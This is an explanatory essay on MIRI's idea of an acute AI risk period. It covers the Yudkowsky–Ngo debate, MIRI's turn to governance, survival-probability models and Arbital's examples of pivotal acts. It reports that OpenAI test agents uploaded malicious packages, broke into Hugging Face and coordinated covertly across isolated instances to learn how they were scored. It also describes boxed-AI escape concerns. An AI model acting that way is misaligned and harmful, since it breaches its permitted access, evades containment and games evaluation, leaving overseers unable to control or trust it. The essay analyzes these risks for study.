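MIRI's adequate project needed a lead, and Yudkowsky later estimated how long that lead might last. In a September 2021 online discussion that MIRI arranged and published, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked him what sort of AI he was worried about aligning. Yudkowsky replied that in the best case, with many social difficulties already out of the way, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI.

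While so few people have the code, they can still agree not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After that, too many people have code that will kill everyone if someone turns up its intelligence. Somebody has to act in the interval to prevent this. He thought the action would probably have to involve a powerful AI, because if people could do it unaided, they could do it now, and no such action seemed to exist.

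He gave no derivation for the estimate, so it is best to treat it as an informed guess, but it still shows how little time the plan allowed. Alder's extra year of alignment work is half the longest interval and four times the shortest. MIRI cared so much about the choice of design because a developer who chose badly, and needed several years to align the design, would have no chance.

Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment research eventually. He suggested that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail, and he thought both were more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. He added that anyone who could do that safely could do some easier pivotal act first.

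Ngo's case depended on the difference between understanding the world and trying to change it. He argued that an AI trained mainly to predict might understand far more than people do and yet have little of the machinery for pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that understanding and pursuing goals have too much in common to separate, just as a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, even if you don't want it to.

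Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreeing about weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only in fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but was more worried about one at Einstein's level. If Ngo was right about how far above that level the safe range extends, developers could have years of useful help before anyone's AI became lethal, and two years would matter less.

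### From an AI to a treaty

By then, MIRI was losing confidence in its own approach. In December 2020 Soares had written that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a supposed April Fool's joke that announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky opened the post by declaring it obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem.

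MIRI adopted a new strategy in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that it now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments weren't willing to go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

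MIRI's reasons were that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that politicians and the public would listen. In 2021 Yudkowsky had told Ngo that no act powerful enough to matter was politically acceptable. Two years later, his article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

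MIRI still aimed to end the acute risk period, and it hoped that humanity might take on a new "megaproject" to do so. It also said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. But alignment's place in the plan had changed. In 2017, the plan was for an aligned AGI to end the danger. Under the new plan, governments would hold off the danger while people solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't think that humans at their present level of ability should even attempt alignment. They wanted people to make themselves smarter first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people.

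A halt suspends the acute risk period only while governments can enforce it. An unused off switch doesn't stop the period, because Birch can keep working until someone presses the switch.

MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better placed to do research, especially technical work that regulators could use for safety standards, than to campaign among the public.

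A commenter on LessWrong objected that MIRI was giving up on alignment too early, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they had been thinking about space and time in the wrong way, and thought a breakthrough within ten years was possible. MIRI researchers' median estimate in late 2023 was that AGI was nine years away, so a breakthrough that took ten years might have come slightly too late.

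### Has it begun?

MIRI did not say when the period starts. As of December 2026, part of the definition clearly applies, because no law or treaty reliably stops a developer from attempting AGI. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published in November 2026, Jurkovic was still looking for someone who could bring about a pause, and suggested lobbying AI companies or the state of California.

Several leading developers also have models of similar capability. One November issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly review, *AI #195* (2026), covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of overall capability and was three points behind on another. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and trail the leaders by some months. If that gap holds when someone builds AGI, the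 period when only a few actors have it will be short, and may be closer to Yudkowsky's three months than to his two years. The true gap is longer than it looks, though, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

People disagree mainly about whether AGI is within these developers' reach and how dangerous it would be. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the abilities that matter for AI research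 are still improving rapidly. Much of the progress has come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Another METR team spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up.

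Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. An AI's capability depends on computing power and on methods that get more out of it. Suppose each supplied half of the old progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

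Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, discoveries grow only with the square root of the work, so two to three times the discoveries would take four to nine times the work. Easy discoveries also run out first, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the work. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. If faster discovery speeds up further discovery, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

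*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued with Yudkowsky about the merits of task-directed AGI, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less sure, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

OpenAI's agents gave a more concrete reason for worry in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) reports that agents the company was testing had already uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software library, in May. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 700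 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

The incidents show that a leading developer could not reliably contain the systems it already had, but not that those systems could have killed everyone. An interest in test scores is also very different from a plan to take over the world. For anyone who already accepts MIRI's view of superintelligence, the incidents are still a bad sign about how the first dangerous attempt would go.

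One reason to think the period hasn't begun is that AI still does some things badly. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training one to choose a good research direction is much harder. If AGI needs that sort of judgement, it may be further off than the time horizons suggest.

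The doubling at Anthropic is also less certain than it sounds. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. At the low end, Cotra's calculation yields a much smaller boost from AI and gives no particular reason to expect superintelligence in a year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and newer ones have come out since.

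Others doubt that even a superintelligence would be so deadly so soon. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that a secret attack on everyone at once would be impossible to organize. This is a good reason to doubt extinction by 2030, but a weaker reason to deny that the acute risk period has begun, because an AI could take control of the future long before it had finished building anything, and permanent loss of control is also an existential catastrophe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the premise more directly. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for lacking the amount of evidence that such a confident title calls for.

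Whether the acute risk period has begun depends largely on what "can build" AGI means. If it means that several developers could build it today, with a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone, the period probably hadn't begun by December 2026. METR's finding about the July models is the best evidence for this, and the models' weak judgement is consistent with it. If it means that several developers are on course to build AGI within a few years and nobody can reliably stop them, the period has very likely begun.

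The looser meaning is more useful to anyone who wants to end the danger, because treaties and new technologies take time to prepare. Jurkovic thinks that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028. He concludes that in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months. Someone who waited for proof that the period had started could easily miss that deadline.

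The proof may also come slowly. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment when it happens. And outsiders can see only part of what goes on inside the companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

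## The arithmetic of survival, and whether the danger is temporary

Once the acute risk period has begun, humanity's chances depend on how long it lasts. Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI risk at Oxford, described this mathematically in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), two years before MIRI published its chain. He considered a future in which every AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff, in which an AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. The chance of survival then decays exponentially until the period ends.

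### Ten projects a year

Call the chance that a single project kills everyone p. Humanity gets through one project with probability 1 − p. To get through two it has to be lucky twice, and if the outcomes are independent, the probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n projects it is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose that ten projects a year become capable of killing everyone, and that each has a 2% chance of doing so, which many people who worry about AI would consider low. Humanity's chance of surviving the first year is 0.98^10, or 82%. The chance of surviving drops below one half during the fourth year and is 13% after ten years.

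Making the projects safer helps less than one might hope. If every developer halves its risk to 1%, the chance of surviving ten years rises to 37%, but after another ten years it falls back to 13%. As long as p stays above some fixed positive level and new projects keep coming, the chance of survival approaches zero.

The chance of survival can also level off while the projects continue. If p halved every year, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, ten projects a year could continue forever and humanity would still have a 67% chance of surviving. This would take steady progress in alignment, and even the most careless developers would have to adopt the resulting methods.

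It is hard to count attempts when the danger comes from systems that are already running, since one of them could go wrong on any day. Researchers then use a hazard rate, h, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cut a period of length T into k equal slices. Humanity survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − hT/k, and all of them with a probability of about (1 − hT/k)^k. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

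e^(−hT).

Ten projects a year at 2% each correspond to a hazard rate of about 0.2 a year, so the two formulas give nearly the same answers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a smaller case, in which a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It is slightly less than 12% because each month's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the previous months.

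If the hazard varies, the chance of survival depends only on its total over the whole period. Gan borrows an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. The group expects this to take a year and a half. The total hazard would then be about 1.39, or nearly 8% a month on average. These figures rest on the forecasters' judgements, not measurements.

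### Four ways to end the period

Dewey thought that a strategy for ending the period had to work despite several difficulties. Governments may nationalize, regulate or restrict AI projects. Building an AI that people can control is harder than building one they can't, and many projects will be unable or unwilling to do the extra work. He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly succeed: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.

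With international coordination, governments would prevent or police dangerous projects. MIRI's original plan was a sovereign AI. In 2017, MIRI hoped for something close to an AI-empowered project, which would use a limited AGI. The last class covers technologies other than AI, perhaps a new means of surveillance that could find every hidden data center.

A year earlier, Dewey had been less willing to name complete solutions. In the slides for *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), he said that accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a powerful AI, and listed safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. But he thought that planning a complete solution was probably too hard, and suggested working to make future people better informed, better coordinated and more knowledgeable about safety. One lesson he drew from climate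 science was that this may take tens to hundreds of years. With ten projects a year, each carrying a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving even thirty years is about one in 430, so this approach makes sense only if people start long before the dangerous projects do.

MIRI's current thinking still fits Dewey's classes fairly well. Its *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance recommends an off switch and a halt, preferably through international cooperation. It also describes a national project in which the United States pushes ahead with AI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In Dewey's terms, this would be an AI-empowered project run by a government.

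*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to illustrate how much coordination might reduce the risk. In the model, three competing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if they race, but 5.8% if they follow a common rule. The 75% is an assumption, again from the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. In either case, humanity would probably survive the remaining risk once, but not if it faced that risk many times.

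### Putting it off

Neither survival formula depends on the date. Suppose governments ban all AGI projects from 2027 to 2037, after which the companies resume as before, with ten projects a year at a 2% risk each. Humanity's chance of surviving the ten years after the ban is still 13%. The ban gives everyone ten more years of life, which is worth a lot, but it doesn't make humanity more likely to survive the period of risk that follows.

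Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the pace of technological development affects total risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they make the same point about speeding up, that faster growth leaves cumulative risk unchanged if it only brings dangerous experiments forward.

A slowdown can increase the risk. Gan, following Bostrom, distinguishes step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger AI, from state hazard, which comes from having a dangerous AI around. If developers take twice as long over the same advances, the step hazard stays the same but the state hazard doubles. During a complete pause there is no step hazard, but existing AIs can still go wrong.

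Delay improves the odds of survival only if people use it to reduce p or h, or to shorten the period. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by roughly one percentage point. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might protect people from. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter here, because together they add only about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year.

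Man-made dangers matter more. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including about 10% from AI. That leaves around 7% for everything else, or 0.07 percentage points a year. On these figures, waiting would be worthwhile even if McAleese had overestimated the progress of alignment tenfold. But McAleese's figure of one percentage point is a guess, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

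### When everyone uses the same method

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same small group of people. If an alignment method works for Alder, it may well work for Birch, if Birch uses it.

Suppose there is a probability q that some shared method makes every project safe. Otherwise, each project has an independent chance p of killing everyone, as before. The chance of survival is then

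q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

This never falls below q, however many projects there are. The table shows the results for ten projects a year at 2% each, first with q at zero and then at 30%.

| Years | Projects | Survival if risks are independent | Survival with a 30% chance of a safe shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 5 | 50 | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 100 | 13% | 39% |
| 20 | 200 | 2% | 31% |

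So the exponential formula alone does not show that humanity is almost certain to die if the period goes on long enough. That conclusion also requires near certainty that no shared method will save everyone.

The case for urgency weakens, but less than the last row might suggest. With independent risks, ending the period at once instead of after ten years raises the chance of survival by 87 percentage points. A 30% chance of a safe shared method reduces that gain by 30%, to 61 points. In general, if the chance of such a method is q, the gain shrinks by the fraction q.

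Surviving for a while would also be evidence that the method works. After ten years and a hundred harmless projects, the probability that everyone has been using a safe method rises from 30% to 76%. The risk from the next project falls from 1.4% to about 0.5%, even though nobody has made anything safer. It would be foolish to rely on this in advance, because if the method doesn't work, there is an 87% chance that nobody will survive the ten years.

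Developers can also learn from accidents that don't kill everyone. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects a similar formula for the many parts of a single AI deployment, partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt at catastrophe will guard against the next.

Shared methods can make a pivotal act more urgent if p is large, as MIRI believes. If p is 90%, and there is a 10% chance that MIRI is wrong and today's methods are safe for everyone, the chance of survival falls to 19% after the first project and 11% after the second, and then hardly changes. Almost all of the danger comes at the start, so a pivotal act five years later would be nearly useless. On this view, the gradual decay in Dewey's model is misleading, and the outcome depends mainly on whether someone can act before the first careless launch.

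### The time of perils

Some people extend this claim beyond AI and say that humanity as a whole is passing through a dangerous era that will end if it survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this era the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage that *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses as an epigraph. Sagan imagined the same story happening on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and find that this knowledge can save lives or take them on an enormous scale. Some civilizations place limits on what they may do and get through, while others perish. Sagan thought that every surviving civilization would have to spread into space to stay alive.

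The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote of the "hinge of history", a time when people have unusual influence over everything that comes later. Danger and influence often go together but don't have to. A generation facing certain destruction by a passing star would have no influence at all, while one writing a constitution for the whole galaxy would have great influence and might be perfectly safe. A pivotal act requires both a danger and somebody able to end it.

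Ord calls the condition that comes after the danger "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. He thinks humanity should reach existential security first, then reflect at length on what to do with its future, and only then do it. MIRI's chain has the same order. But MIRI's stable period requires only that no catastrophe is imminent, while existential security requires lasting protection against every existential risk, including engineered pandemics and risks nobody has thought of yet.

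The difference matters for the billion-year sense of "pivotal act". For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk per century must be about one in fourteen million. Even at 1% per century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting that long. So unless the danger eventually drops almost to nothing, very few actions of any kind will matter in a billion years.

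### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad turned this into an objection to the idea that reducing existential risk has enormous value. He first set it out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), using a model he took from Ord. A later version, *High risk, low reward*, gives the proofs.

Let v be the value of a century of human existence, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century, which never changes. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

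v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20%, the whole future is worth just four centuries. With r at 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. Humanity's chance of getting through the century goes up by fr. Getting through it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. The gain is therefore

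fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove but also less of a future to save. Halving one century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Even abolishing all risk for a hundred years would gain only one century's worth of value, because the danger would return afterwards and extinction would only be delayed. This would be a wonderful achievement by ordinary standards, but it is far smaller than what people mean by astronomical stakes.

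Supposing that future centuries will be better than this one doesn't help much. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20%. If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth four and a half centuries. Much faster growth makes the cut worth more, but in each of these models it is also worth more to optimists, because they expect a low r and therefore many more of the valuable later centuries.

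Thorstad also considers an action that reduces the risk in every century. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Eliminating the risk forever would have infinite value in this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

A pivotal act comes closer than most proposals, though it removes only the danger from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's figures for the coming century applied to every century. Removing the AI risk for good would reduce the total risk per century from one in six to about 7%, and the expected future would grow from five centuries to about thirteen. That is far better than fv allows, but far short of a billion years, because some other catastrophe would eventually end that future.

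Great value therefore requires the danger to end, and Thorstad works out how soon and how completely. Suppose the risk is r for the next N centuries and then falls to a much lower level. Let V be the value of living in the safe world that follows. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The first part can't be more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe world, multiplied by what it is worth. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with r at 20%, include these:

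| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The time of perils must be short, or humanity probably won't survive it. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend has good reason to devote everything to staying alive, but someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the first few days. The risk afterwards must also be very low, because otherwise getting through the time of perils isn't worth much.

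Thorstad doubts that either condition holds. He examines three reasons for expecting safety and finds each too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Even if all countries joined together, the stake in survival of a country with 5% of the world's people would grow at most twentyfold.

Another reason to think the danger is temporary comes from economics. In 2020 Aschenbrenner argued that risk may rise and then fall as people get richer, because they care less about further luxuries and more about staying alive. Thorstad replies that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry pessimists come mostly from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Each country would also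 prefer the others to pay for the whole world's safety.

Colonies in space would protect humanity against asteroids, but natural disasters are a tiny part of the total risk. A few settlers on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside what is probably the most important reason to think the danger is temporary, which is that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage existential risks. He considers the questions this raises too difficult to settle in one paper. MIRI and Bostrom have based most of their hopes on some version of this idea. So Thorstad's formulas apply to their plans, but his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space travel don't show that the plans would fail.

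### Replies to Thorstad

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the danger will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to stop biological attacks, small local supply chains to make economies hard to destroy, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI. AI police could enforce treaties for billions of years. He argues that if the chance of reaching such a state is better than even, uncertainty about reaching it cannot make the expected future short.

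This is because we should average the values of the possible futures, not their risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 50% chance that it soon drops to 0.01%. The first future is worth four centuries and the second about ten thousand, so the average is about five thousand. Averaging the risks first would give about 10% per century, and a future with that risk is worth only nine centuries. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that over long periods the lowest plausible discount rate dominates in the same way. The same arithmetic applied to the shared method, where a probability q of safety set a minimum for everyone's chances.

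A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* explained this with basketball. If you expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably better than you thought, not just lucky. Likewise, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was probably lower than 10% per century all along, and the eightieth century will probably be fairly safe too.

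*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a different kind of danger from nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war recurs every year that countries have nuclear weapons. But whether superintelligence is possible, and whether humanity survives its arrival, may each be settled once. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low.

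The idea of a single trial conflicts with Dewey's model, in which each project is a new trial. The danger ends after one trial only if the first success prevents later projects or makes them safe. McAleese similarly treats superintelligence as a single spike of risk, after which an aligned system could eliminate all further dangers. Whether it would do so depends on what its builders designed it for. Anyone who uses the single trial to answer Thorstad therefore assumes that the first success will include something like a pivotal act.

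People also disagreed about what to expect before looking at any particular technology. One commenter on Thorstad's forum post argued that the surprising thing is that risk is high now, after hundreds of thousands of years when it must have been low, and that anyone who accepts this should not find a later fall much more surprising. A critic replied that if big changes in risk are rare, the present level will probably persist, and that it is a mistake to argue about this without considering technology in detail. The second point seems right, since nuclear weapons were also new once and the danger from them has lasted more than eighty years.

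Thorstad accepts that even a small chance of a time of perils can restore a lot of value. He imagines an opponent who puts that chance at one in 100,000. If the opponent previously thought that the best work for the far future was 10^15 times better than the best alternative, it is now only 10^10 times better. That is still a huge advantage, but Thorstad has other objections, such as the possibility that the future will be bad, and he hopes that each will remove a few more zeros. Shulman thinks the chance is better than even, so for him this objection reduces the advantage by less than half.

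*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model in which a greater risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, because its members are less sure that anyone will benefit from long-term investments. The society then spends less on preventing extinction just when it needs to spend more. The paper proposes binding international agreements as a remedy, including coordination on AI safety.

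The case for ending the acute risk period can rest on the lives of people alive today, whatever one believes about the far future. There are about eight billion of them, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the benefit of people alive today alone.

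## What is pivotal and what is only helpful

Raising humanity's chance of surviving AI by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, but it wouldn't be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's standard. He explains the distinction mainly through examples, which are collected on Arbital. In these examples, "pivotal" has the winning sense, which concerns humanity's odds.

### Theorems, truckers and uploads

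One example is a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because this sounds safe. Bob keeps thinking of ways it could escape or manipulate people, and Alice keeps adding precautions. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. She limits its answers to a few bits. By the end, the AI can only write proofs of theorems people chose beforehand. A simple program checks each proof and reports whether it is valid, and nobody reads the proof itself.

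Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he thinks it is now useless. Alice suggests asking the AI whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the prime numbers, is provable. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she says the AI could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. He replies that alignment researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If MIRI had owned the box from the beginning, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a month. Letting the AI suggest its own theorems would be more useful, but it could then influence how people design later AIs, and Bob would stop trusting it.

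Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis alongside curing cancer, among events that are not astronomically significant. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day. So far Arbital's classification looks right. The proof gives mathematicians a great deal to study, but it has not changed which systems AI developers can build or how much they know about making them safe.

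Yudkowsky was alarmed nonetheless. He called the result the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared it to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of enriched uranium. His alarm is consistent with the old list, because the theorem itself is harmless but a machine that can prove it may be close to one that can do far more dangerous things. Williams points out that it may not be, since a talent for proofs might not carry over to other kinds of tasks, such as planning a wedding.

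The paper on robotic vehicles and unemployed truckers is not pivotal because truckers' jobs contribute very little to the risk of an AI arms race. Suppose that these jobs account for 1% of what determines economic growth, that growth accounts for 5% of how countries get along, and that how they get along accounts for 10% of the risk. Truckers' jobs then account for 0.005% of the risk. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a tiny product.

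Uploading the fifty researchers, by contrast, completely changes the best strategy for everyone else overnight. In this example, the builders have forbidden their AI to model human minds in any detail. It can still build microscopic machines, and it works out how to scan brains and run them accurately without simulating a whole one as a test. The uploads run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each researcher gets about 27 years per calendar day. If Birch is eight months from launching its AI, each has more than 6,600 years to solve alignment and check their work, instead of the eight months they would have had without being uploaded.

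These cases suggest a test, which is whether an action changes what decides the outcome or only adds one more input to a large pool. Suppose that all mathematical progress could add five percentage points to humanity's chances, and that the theorem-prover would increase the useful part of that progress by 1%. The theorem-prover then adds about 0.05 points. The uploads, by contrast, add to a pool that would otherwise be empty, because nobody else was close to producing any.

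Whether an input counts as pivotal can depend on which pool of inputs it is compared with. Fifty uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed do as much thinking as half a million ordinary researchers, so they would dominate even a pool that included everyone already working on alignment. An input also isn't pivotal just because it is the only one of its kind. Arbital's example of a perfectly safe "AI" is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which may be the only such rock in the world but won't change who wins.

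### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky also explains the difference with a deck of cards. A few of the cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences, and the rest stand for everything else AI researchers produce. A dealer turns the cards over one by one. If the first ace is red, the future goes well, and if it is black, everyone dies.

He was answering people who say that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because that is what most customers want. This may be true, and voice assistants may well come first, but selling them doesn't stop research on general AI.

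Suppose there are 110 cards, of which one is a red ace and nine are black aces, and the dealer turns over one card a month. Each ace is equally likely to come up first, so the chance of a good outcome is one in ten. With R red aces and B black ones, it is

R / (R + B).

The other cards don't appear in the formula. They affect only how long the game lasts, which is about ten months on average. If someone shuffles in another hundred ordinary cards, the game lasts about nineteen months, and the chance of a red ace is still 10%. If the dealer works 1% more slowly, the game lasts about three days longer.

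In a deck with fifty red aces and fifty black ones, painting one black ace red raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. This is the improvement worth 80 million lives, and Arbital calls it highly desirable but not pivotal. In the deck with ten aces, painting eight of the black ones red raises the chance from 10% to 90%, which is pivotal. Yudkowsky suggests this as an illustration of what the uploads might do, though the dealer would still deal and humanity could still lose.

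He also imagines a joker that ends the game before any ace appears, which rules out the red aces along with the black ones. A pivotal act in the prevention sense would remove all the black aces and leave the red ones in. B would then be zero, and the chance of a good outcome would be 100%.

The deck analogy is misleading in one respect, because the aces in a deck stay fixed during the deal, while alignment researchers are trying to make AI less dangerous as it develops. Slowing AI development can therefore improve the odds by giving them more time.

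An improvement becomes pivotal somewhere between one percentage point and eighty, but Arbital doesn't specify where. One of the borderline cases it lists is a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, a level that about one person in eleven reaches today. An expensive treatment that adds five points and doesn't work reliably on very clever people is not significant, while one that makes the cleverest people far cleverer than anyone alive could be pivotal. The gene therapy falls between these because it would produce billions of capable people but would not make the best alignment researchers any better.

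The other borderline case is a world government with powerful means of monitoring dangerous technologies. Such a government could keep Birch from building its AI, which seems to be what Alder's staff are looking for, but only if it recognized which projects are dangerous and kept wanting to stop them.

### Four hard cases

Suppose ten projects a year each carry a 2% risk of killing everyone, and Birch runs one of them. If a government closes Birch for good, humanity's chance of surviving ten years rises from 13% to 16%. That saves about 240 million lives in expectation, though everyone would still most likely die. This assumes that nobody takes Birch's place, but its engineers could go and work for Cedar. And if the government closes Alder by mistake, it removes the only red ace.

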